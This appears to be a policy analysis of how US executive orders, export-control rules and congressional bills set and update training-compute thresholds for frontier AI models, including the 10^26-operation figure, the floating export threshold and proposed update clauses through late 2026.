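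The two main changes for clusters would have had opposite effects. Tripling the required network speed would have excluded clusters with slower connections, which are less suited to training large models. Dropping the single-data-centre condition would have included clusters spread over several buildings or sites, removing an obvious way to avoid the duty.

"Without sparsity" matters because chipmakers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the figure. A cluster would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at the ordinary peak speed the European Commission uses for that chip, but only half as many at the advertised speed. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting them as one.

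BIS retained the biological threshold but left it out of the regulation. The order's interim figures applied only until Commerce defined its own conditions, so if BIS had issued the final rule without setting a biological condition elsewhere, a developer could have argued that the 10^23 figure had lapsed.

The proposed rule also changed, perhaps unintentionally, what the threshold applied to. The order's interim threshold covered the computing power used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule covered any single "training run" above 10^26 operations. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including pre-training and fine-tuning. If a company used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but the company could argue that it had carried out two runs, each below the threshold. Generating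 synthetic data probably would not have counted either, since a model does not learn from data while generating it. The EU avoids the problem of separate runs by counting training compute cumulatively.

#### Quarterly reports

Companies would have reported by email every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notification would have covered activities planned for the next six months, so BIS would usually have heard about a large training run before it started. BIS would then have sent questions on at least the topics listed in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to reply to any request for clarification.

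A company that stopped training such models would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. If it notified BIS on 15 April 2025 of a training run and planned no more, it would have had to send confirmations until 15 January 2027.

The duty applied to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The estimate may be low, because BIS could ask about more than the listed topics, but the burden is still small for a company able to train at this scale.

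#### How BIS planned to update the conditions

BIS wrote that it expected to update the conditions "based on technological advancements, as necessary and appropriate", but the proposal included no timetable, formula or trigger for updates. The thresholds would have been part of the regulation, so changing them would have required amending it, with another 30-day comment period and another set of written responses. Adopting the rule would therefore have made the threshold harder for Commerce to change than it was under the order.

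BIS hinted that it would raise or narrow the threshold. It expected the number of companies doing this work to grow, and noted that updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time", which would require such a change. BIS apparently wanted the system to cover only a small group of very large developers, much as the European Commission's outside experts later recommended for the EU.

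The first proposal came 317 days after the order was signed. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported, the largest training runs would have grown more than threefold in that time. The delay mattered little in 2024, because BIS judged that 10^26 was still above "all or virtually all models in use". If later updates had taken as long, the largest training runs would already have passed the threshold by the time it was changed.

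#### Comments on the threshold

BIS invited comments on the quarterly schedule, on how to collect and store sensitive information, and on the thresholds. It allowed 30 days for comments, the minimum under the Act. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

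Mehra made a related criticism in the January 2025 brief, arguing that "artificial computing thresholds" and disclosure duties would slow American developers in a race with China. The proposed rule is weak evidence for this because it required companies to notify BIS and answer its questions, but did not make them wait for permission before training or releasing a model.

The Act required BIS to answer the comments in writing with any final rule. BIS never published one, so there is no official account of whether the comments would have persuaded it to change the number.

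### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. That order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), cancelled dozens of his predecessor's orders. AGORA's entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the BIS rule only as a proposal.

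| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the interim thresholds |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models |
| 28 January 2024 | The 90-day deadline for requiring reports, and for proposing the cloud regulations, falls |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes its proposed rule |
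| 11 October 2024 | The comment period closes |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order, with no final rule in place |
| 17 March 2025 | He reports the revocation to the Speaker of the House |

The letter to the Speaker in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) cites two laws on emergency powers, presumably because section 4.2(c) had relied on them.

BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period and the revocation, which was probably enough time to finish a short rule. But Trump, who had promised to repeal the order, won the presidential election less than four weeks into that period. BIS may have seen little point in finishing a rule that the next administration would oppose.

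### What a later president can undo

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, with no notice, public comment or vote. The interim thresholds had no other legal source, so the duty to apply them ended with the order. The proposed rule had never bound anyone, and BIS could leave it unfinished.

A final rule would have lasted somewhat longer. Revoking the order would not have removed the rule from the federal regulations, because BIS had also based it on the Defense Production Act and on an older order that delegates the Act's powers. To repeal the rule properly, BIS would have had to publish a proposal, take comments for 30 days and respond to them, which would probably have taken at least two or three months. BIS could have tried to suspend the rule temporarily first, but would have had to explain the urgency.

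Congress could remove such a rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act, which allows a recent regulation to be canceled by simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a rule that is substantially the same without a new law. For rules issued late in a session, the review period carries over into the next Congress, so it would have covered any final rule that BIS issued after the comments closed. Finishing the rule in late 2024 therefore risked preventing a later administration from reissuing it.

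An administration hostile to the rule could have weakened it without repealing it. Companies would still have had to send notifications, but BIS could have asked them very little in response, or raised the threshold to a level no company was near. A president can change a threshold unless Congress sets it by statute, as several bills propose.

A later president could also restore the reporting duty quickly. Revoking the 2023 order removed the instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705, so a new order could restore interim thresholds on the day it was signed. BIS sent its first survey 88 days after the 2023 order and could probably move faster a second time. Trump's order on advanced AI, signed in June 2026, shares some tasks with Biden's but relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

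Any revival under the same statute depends on Congress keeping the Defense Production Act in force. Most of the Act, including section 705, lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then renewed it until 30 September 2026, and *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in mid-September that the Act was due to expire in December. Under section 705, the power to demand information continues for two years after the Act is no longer in effect. But the Act's expiry clause also covers section 705, so a company that received a questionnaire after a lapse would have a fair argument for refusing to answer it.

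## Compute thresholds in US export controls

Five days before President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published another rule that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of their largest models abroad. Its threshold could rise without an amendment whenever someone openly published a good enough model. BIS never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

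### What the rule covered

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which lists goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. The entry covered exports to any destination of the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would normally have approved licences for 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refused them for everywhere else. Companies headquartered in the friendly group mostly did not need a licence if they met security conditions. The control also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to US export rules. Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet.

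BIS gave two reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. Developers had already stored smaller models at sites across the world, and foreign companies offered similar ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected models trained with that much compute to make threats to national security significantly easier to carry out. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

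The rule left openly published weights alone. BIS knew of no open model above 10^26 and judged that, for now, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. A company could also train an open model further and keep the result outside the control, as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, probably by mistake, since a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25.)

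Like the EU's guidelines, the rule counted pre-training and later fine-tuning together, but it treated synthetic data more strictly. If more than a tenth of the training operations involved private text generated by a single model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that text. If that model's weights were also private, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

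Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, a fifth of them on private text generated by its own older model. If the older model was also private and took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the new model's total would be at least 1.3 × 10^26, and it would need a licence. The European Commission's guidelines would not count the operations used to train the older model.

### How the threshold could rise by itself

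BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model (one whose weights are private) if anyone could download a better one. A note to entry 4E091 therefore tied the threshold to the best open model. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the most advanced openly published model, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Call this number N.
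3. Exempt any closed model trained with fewer than N operations, even if it took more than 10^26.

The note adds that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". On the most natural reading, the effective threshold T was therefore:

T = max(10^26, highest value N has reached)

The table follows a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations through some invented events.

| Event | N | Effective threshold | Licence needed for the closed model? |
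|---|---|---|---|
| The rule takes effect | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Yes |
| A developer publishes a much stronger open model | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the compute needed | 10^26, but the note keeps it at 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| A developer publishes an even stronger open model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No |

The third row shows why BIS wanted N never to fall. If N had fallen, the closed model would have come back under export controls because of someone else's research paper, perhaps after its developer had already stored copies abroad. BIS could still have lowered the threshold, but only by amending the rule.

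ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards". The developer of the open model could be from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American export controls by publishing a strong enough model. This follows from the reasoning that a hostile government gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

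According to the preamble, the exemption covers closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares models by training operations. Suppose the effective threshold is 2 × 10^26 operations. A company with secret, more efficient methods could use 1.9 × 10^26 to train a model stronger than any open one, and the model would be exempt. Another company might use 2.5 × 10^26 inefficiently, produce a model weaker than the best open one, and still need a licence. BIS had reason to expect the first problem, since it wrote that secret algorithmic advances gave closed-model developers more capability for the same compute.

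Efficient open models would also have been a problem. If open developers catch up by publishing better methods instead of using more compute, N barely rises. DeepSeek's efficient models would probably not have moved the threshold at all, however many closed models they outperformed.

The threshold could rise without a new rule, but exporters could not safely use the higher figure until a government office had calculated N. A company could classify its own model only by relying on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If none existed, it had to ask BIS for a ruling.

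### A timetable for chips

The same rule used a simpler method to update its limits on chips. It expressed those limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Approved data-centre companies could install a limited amount of total processing performance (TPP) in each country outside the friendly group. The limit rose in stages from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000 H100s). The Bureau of Industry and Security set these figures about 12 months behind the computing clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It planned to review later years' limits annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

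A timetable lets companies plan because they know the future limits. But its accuracy depends on the agency's forecast, and BIS was unwilling to forecast beyond 2027. The floating threshold for model weights needed no forecast, but nobody could know what it would be in a year.

### Why BIS can move quickly

BIS issued both rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762 of that act exempts export controls from the usual requirements to publish a proposed rule, take comments before finalising it and delay its effective date. It also exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review, which still applies to rules under the Defense Production Act. A company therefore has fewer ways to challenge a new export threshold in court.

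BIS never finished its reporting rule, but it put the AI Diffusion Rule into force quickly by issuing it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Most companies had until 15 May to comply, and BIS accepted comments until the same date.

BIS still needs time to decide what a rule should say. It spent about a year working on the AI Diffusion Rule with other departments and the intelligence agencies. But once the government has agreed on a threshold, BIS can put it into law within days.

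The Bureau of Industry and Security can loosen a control just as quickly. Its final rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. The change applies only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100, falls within those limits.

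### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

In May 2025, when most companies would have had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Industry and several allied governments had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

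The announcement did not repeal the regulation, so entry 4E091 stayed in the published rules for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, it remained unclear which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid, because some repeated earlier guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the entry on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also removed most of the other provisions, but it kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. The floating threshold had formally been in force for 22 months, but no exporter had needed to determine its value.

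### The new limit on remote computing

The November rule deals with foreign companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country even if it would have needed a licence to import them.

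Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based there. Data centres that begin providing such a service after receiving the chips also need a licence, and those that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

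"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, either at one data centre or across several that work as a single system. Running at half their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year, just enough to train a model above the EU threshold, but would need more than eight years to reach 10^26. The limit is well below what a company needs for frontier training, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security also wants to restrict access to the computing power used to run advanced models. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be enough to reach 12,000,000 TPP.

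The 12,000,000 figure is in the regulation, so BIS has to amend the regulation to change it, but the amending rule can take effect at once. The new rule's summary describes a quicker way to add to the list of countries where exporters need a licence because of smuggling risks. The Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The summary mentions no such power to change the figure.

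Commerce has the legal authority to set the threshold, but other parts of the government may have chosen it. In an unusual press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment in particular on the threshold and how it combines linked data centres.

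### Federal action in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Entry 4E091 was still in the published rules then, but BIS wrote in November that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so Commerce presumably relied on some other export power.

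The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular item. BIS used such a letter in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of A100 and H100 chips to China. It doesn't have to publish these letters or base them on a compute figure.

President Trump's June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the overall result a licensing system in practice.

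No compute threshold for the Trump administration's AI testing framework appears to be public. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Officials may be using a compute figure, test results or their own judgement of each model to decide what the framework covers. If they are using a compute figure, they could change it without telling anyone, and a developer planning a large training run would have to ask them whether the framework covered it.

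## How bills in Congress would let the threshold be changed

A threshold in an act of Congress would be public, and a president could not cancel it alone, the way President Trump cancelled the 2023 order. But Congress can take years to change a law, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold every year. Members of Congress have therefore proposed several ways to let the threshold change after enactment. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

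The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed clause, which would let an under secretary of commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Other bills would leave the decision to Congress or give it entirely to an agency.

| Bill | Who could change the threshold | What happens if Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Congress, after a recommendation from Commerce every two years | The old threshold stays |
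| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | The Energy Secretary proposes a new definition and Congress approves it | The old definition stays |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | A Commerce under secretary, upwards only | The increase takes effect |
| Moran's incident-reporting bill | The agency | The agency's threshold applies |

Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the 2024 bill died in January 2025, and sponsors of the current ones will have to reintroduce them after 3 January 2027. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

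### Bills that keep the decision in Congress

Republican Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act about two weeks before the end of the 2023–24 Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have recommended changes to the threshold every two years, but the old threshold would have applied until Congress passed another law. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so 41 senators could have kept an outdated threshold in place.

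The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the executive branch a slightly larger role. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Because the Secretary would propose a whole definition, the proposal could raise or lower the threshold, or replace compute with another criterion.

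The Secretary would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the plan must "recommend evidence-based standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements" and oversight structures informed by the test results. Congress might therefore have some evidence about what these systems can do before it voted on a new definition. The EU's legislators and President Biden's drafters did not have such evidence in 2023.

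In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered workforce development, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft wrote the 10^26 threshold into its definition of a frontier model. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, describes the section containing that definition as a list of definitions and mentions no power there to change them.

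An agency cannot change a number in a statutory definition, even when the number produces absurd results. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires permits for facilities that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. When the Environmental Protection Agency began regulating greenhouse gases, those limits would have covered millions of small sources, so the agency raised the limit for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. The Supreme Court held in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that the agency could not rewrite the numbers. Without an update clause, Commerce likewise could not change a compute threshold set by statute, even if models above it became ordinary.

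### Why Congress cannot simply object

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relies on a joint resolution because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Jagdish Chadha was a student who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States, but the House overruled the judge by a vote of its own, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court struck down that part of the statute, and within two weeks it had applied the same principle to congressional vetoes of agency regulations.

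Congress therefore could not copy the EU system, in which either the Parliament or the Council can block a new threshold on its own. It can instead require a joint resolution of approval, which goes through the same steps as any other law. The Energy Secretary's proposal would then fail if Congress did nothing, whereas an EU delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

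Even when a statute lets an agency adopt a rule by itself, Congress can cancel the rule by passing a resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, but the president must sign it, and presidents rarely want to cancel their own administration's rules. Congress used the act successfully only once before 2017 and has mostly used it just after a change of president.

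If a statute allowed Commerce to raise the threshold to 10^27 and Commerce did so in 2027, Democrats could pass a resolution of disapproval with only their own votes. If President Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Based on the November results, they would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. If Commerce instead reviewed the threshold and left it unchanged, Congress would have no new rule to cancel.

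### The one-way power in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of their June draft into a separate bill within seven weeks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The two representatives introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

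The July version defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The text misprints the figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives it correctly.

The power to change the threshold is in section 3(f), under which the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" it. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, without a Senate vote. The same power covers the amounts of money that divide developers into tiers:

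| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for an annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Submit to ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

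A company's revenue and spending matter only if it has trained a frontier model or started to train one. Suppose a company has spent $12 billion on AI and its largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If the Under Secretary doubled the spending minimum for the top tier, the company would drop one tier and keep most of its duties. The company would lose all its duties if the Under Secretary instead raised the compute threshold to 5 × 10^26, because its largest model would no longer count as a frontier model.

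The bill gives the Under Secretary a more specific goal than Article 51(3) gives the European Commission. Each threshold should cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight. The Under Secretary must also consider more efficient algorithms and hardware, training costs, inflation and the likely effect on developers.

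At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. An increase requires a proposed rule and public comments, and cannot take effect until 180 days after the final rule is published. Even if Commerce moved quickly, publishing a proposal on 1 February 2027 and the final rule on 1 July, the new threshold could not apply until 28 December. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would by then be about three and a half times as large as when the rule was proposed. Over the full two years allowed between reviews, they would grow sixteenfold.

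Section 3(f) has a drafting slip similar to the one in Article 51(3). It refers to lettered subsections of section 2, which has numbered paragraphs. The intended meaning is clear enough because the letters correspond to the numbers. For example, l, the twelfth letter, refers to paragraph 12, which defines a frontier model.

Moran's incident-reporting bill would give its agency more freedom, because the agency would set the thresholds itself instead of starting from a figure fixed in the bill. The agency could presumably lower them later if smaller models began to cause serious incidents.

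### What judges would make of these clauses

Two recent Supreme Court rulings limit what agencies can do with unclear statutes, but neither poses much risk to a clause like section 3(f). *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They must still respect a choice that Congress expressly gave to an agency, and section 3(f) tells the Under Secretary to choose the level the Under Secretary "determines is best calculated" to meet the goal. A court would review the reasons for the number but would not replace it with its own.

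*Loper Bright* matters more for how companies count compute. The July bill doesn't mention the operations used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU usually counts. Commerce could publish its view on whether they count, but a judge would not have to accept it. A company that would cross the threshold only if those operations counted might not know for certain whether it was a frontier developer until a court ruled.

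In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered how much power Congress may give an agency. The Federal Communications Commission decides how much telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and the challengers wanted Congress to set a cap or a rate. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three because the statute gave the agency adequate guidance on how much to raise. Section 3(f) contains a starting number, a goal and a list of factors, so it would probably survive a similar challenge. A bill that left the threshold entirely to an agency would be more vulnerable to one, although the ruling doesn't require Congress to supply a number if it gives enough guidance.

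### The bills of November and December 2026

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revised bill sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

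Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing advanced models, so anyone who could change the definition of an advanced model would decide which companies need that approval. A small error in the definition could delay a harmless product or allow the release of a dangerous one, whereas a small error in a reporting threshold produces some unnecessary paperwork.

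The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The release includes no compute threshold or process for changing one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills but doesn't give a threshold or an update clause for any of them. It does quote an unusual power in the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, make companies keep to limits "on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Compute is an obvious input, so the centre might be able to restrict how much computation a company uses,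 which is a far stronger power than deciding when it must file a report. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and the largest training runs would have grown about eightfold by then.

### The dispute over 10^25 in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. The draft set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, which is the same as the EU's threshold and a tenth of the one in the July FRONTIER Act.

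David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier, and thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He argued that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

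Sacks has a point about cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^25 operations costs only $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and 10^26 would cost about ten times as much. But "most of Silicon Valley" still looks like an exaggeration, since many AI startups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. Minimum levels of revenue or spending, like those in the FRONTIER Act, could also exempt a startup from the more expensive duties.

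"Eventually" is the more important word in Sacks's objection because it makes the objection partly about the update clause. A regulator with the power to raise the threshold could keep small companies exempt as training gets cheaper. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), Anthropic's draft is rigid in at least one other respect, because Commerce could never set standards for the outside evaluators who assess models or for what makes a model safe enough.

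Anthropic seems not to have answered Sacks publicly on the threshold. It responded to AI safety advocates, who thought the draft was too weak and objected to how it would override state laws. Hashim reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the language on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promised revision.

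### Should the power only go upwards?

An upward-only power would address much of Sacks's complaint. A startup planning a model just below the threshold would know that no regulator could lower the threshold below the model's compute halfway through training. That probably makes it easier for members who distrust regulators to vote for a bill. An upward-only power also suits the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, who want to cover only a few of the largest developers, because those developers keep using more compute.

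A power only to raise the bill's dollar amounts makes sense, since inflation almost always pushes prices up. But better algorithms can be a reason to lower the compute threshold. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to consider them but gives no power to lower the threshold in response. If a new method allowed a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations to help people build biological weapons, lowering the threshold would serve the bill's goal, but the Under Secretary would have to leave it at 10^26.

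The European Commission could designate such a model individually. The July FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision, and its emergency power to stop a dangerous model applies only to frontier models. Raising the threshold would therefore also exempt more models from that power, though other federal powers might still apply to them.

Undoing a mistaken increase might be difficult too. Suppose the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and then found serious risks in models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could argue that the power to make rules normally includes the power to repeal them, and that repealing the earlier regulation would only restore the number Congress chose. A company that faced new duties as a result would reply that a repeal lowers the threshold, and that the bill allows only increases. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to defer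 to the Under Secretary's reading of the bill. As in the EU, an increase might never reach a court, because a campaign group would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal judges require.

Banking law offers a rough precedent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets and let the Federal Reserve raise, but not lower, the threshold for some requirements. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review attributed the failure partly to the weaker standards and supervision that followed the 2018 law. The Federal Reserve had kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but the Under Secretary would have no comparable power.

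State law could cover developers that a higher federal threshold exempts, depending on how far the federal law overrides it. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. If a court applied that ban to developers below the federal threshold as well, raising the threshold would free a company from federal duties without letting a state replace them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that the similar June draft's override of state laws made an otherwise good framework harmful on balance. None of the three bills under consideration in December overrides stronger state laws, so a state could still cover the models that a federal increase left out.

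Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, supported the July bill, arguing that "freezing" rules in place won't work, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. He was mainly praising its system of independent verifiers. The bill does freeze the lower limit on compute at 10^26, even though nobody can be sure how capable a smaller model will be in two years.

A power only to raise the threshold would be safer if the threshold started lower. A bill could start at 10^25, as Anthropic proposed, use minimum levels of revenue and spending to spare startups most of the work, and let Commerce raise the threshold as it learned which models were harmless. Alternatively, Congress could keep 10^26 and make the threshold harder to lower than to raise, for example by letting Commerce raise it by regulation but requiring a joint resolution to lower it. This would protect companies from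 a sudden change, but the government would be slow to respond if a new training method made smaller models dangerous.

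## The arguments for raising, lowering or replacing the numbers

Most of the update clauses in EU law and the American bills essentially instruct regulators to keep the threshold in line with technology. Regulators can interpret that instruction in two ways, and the resulting thresholds now differ by a factor of about 100,000.

### Two ways to keep up

A regulator may want the threshold to stay at the same distance from the most advanced models. It then has to rise as fast as the largest training runs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a nonprofit research institute, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, so the equivalent three years later would be:

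10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

Or the regulator may want the threshold to mark a fixed level of capability. It then has to fall as developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year:

10^25 ÷ 10^3 = 10^22

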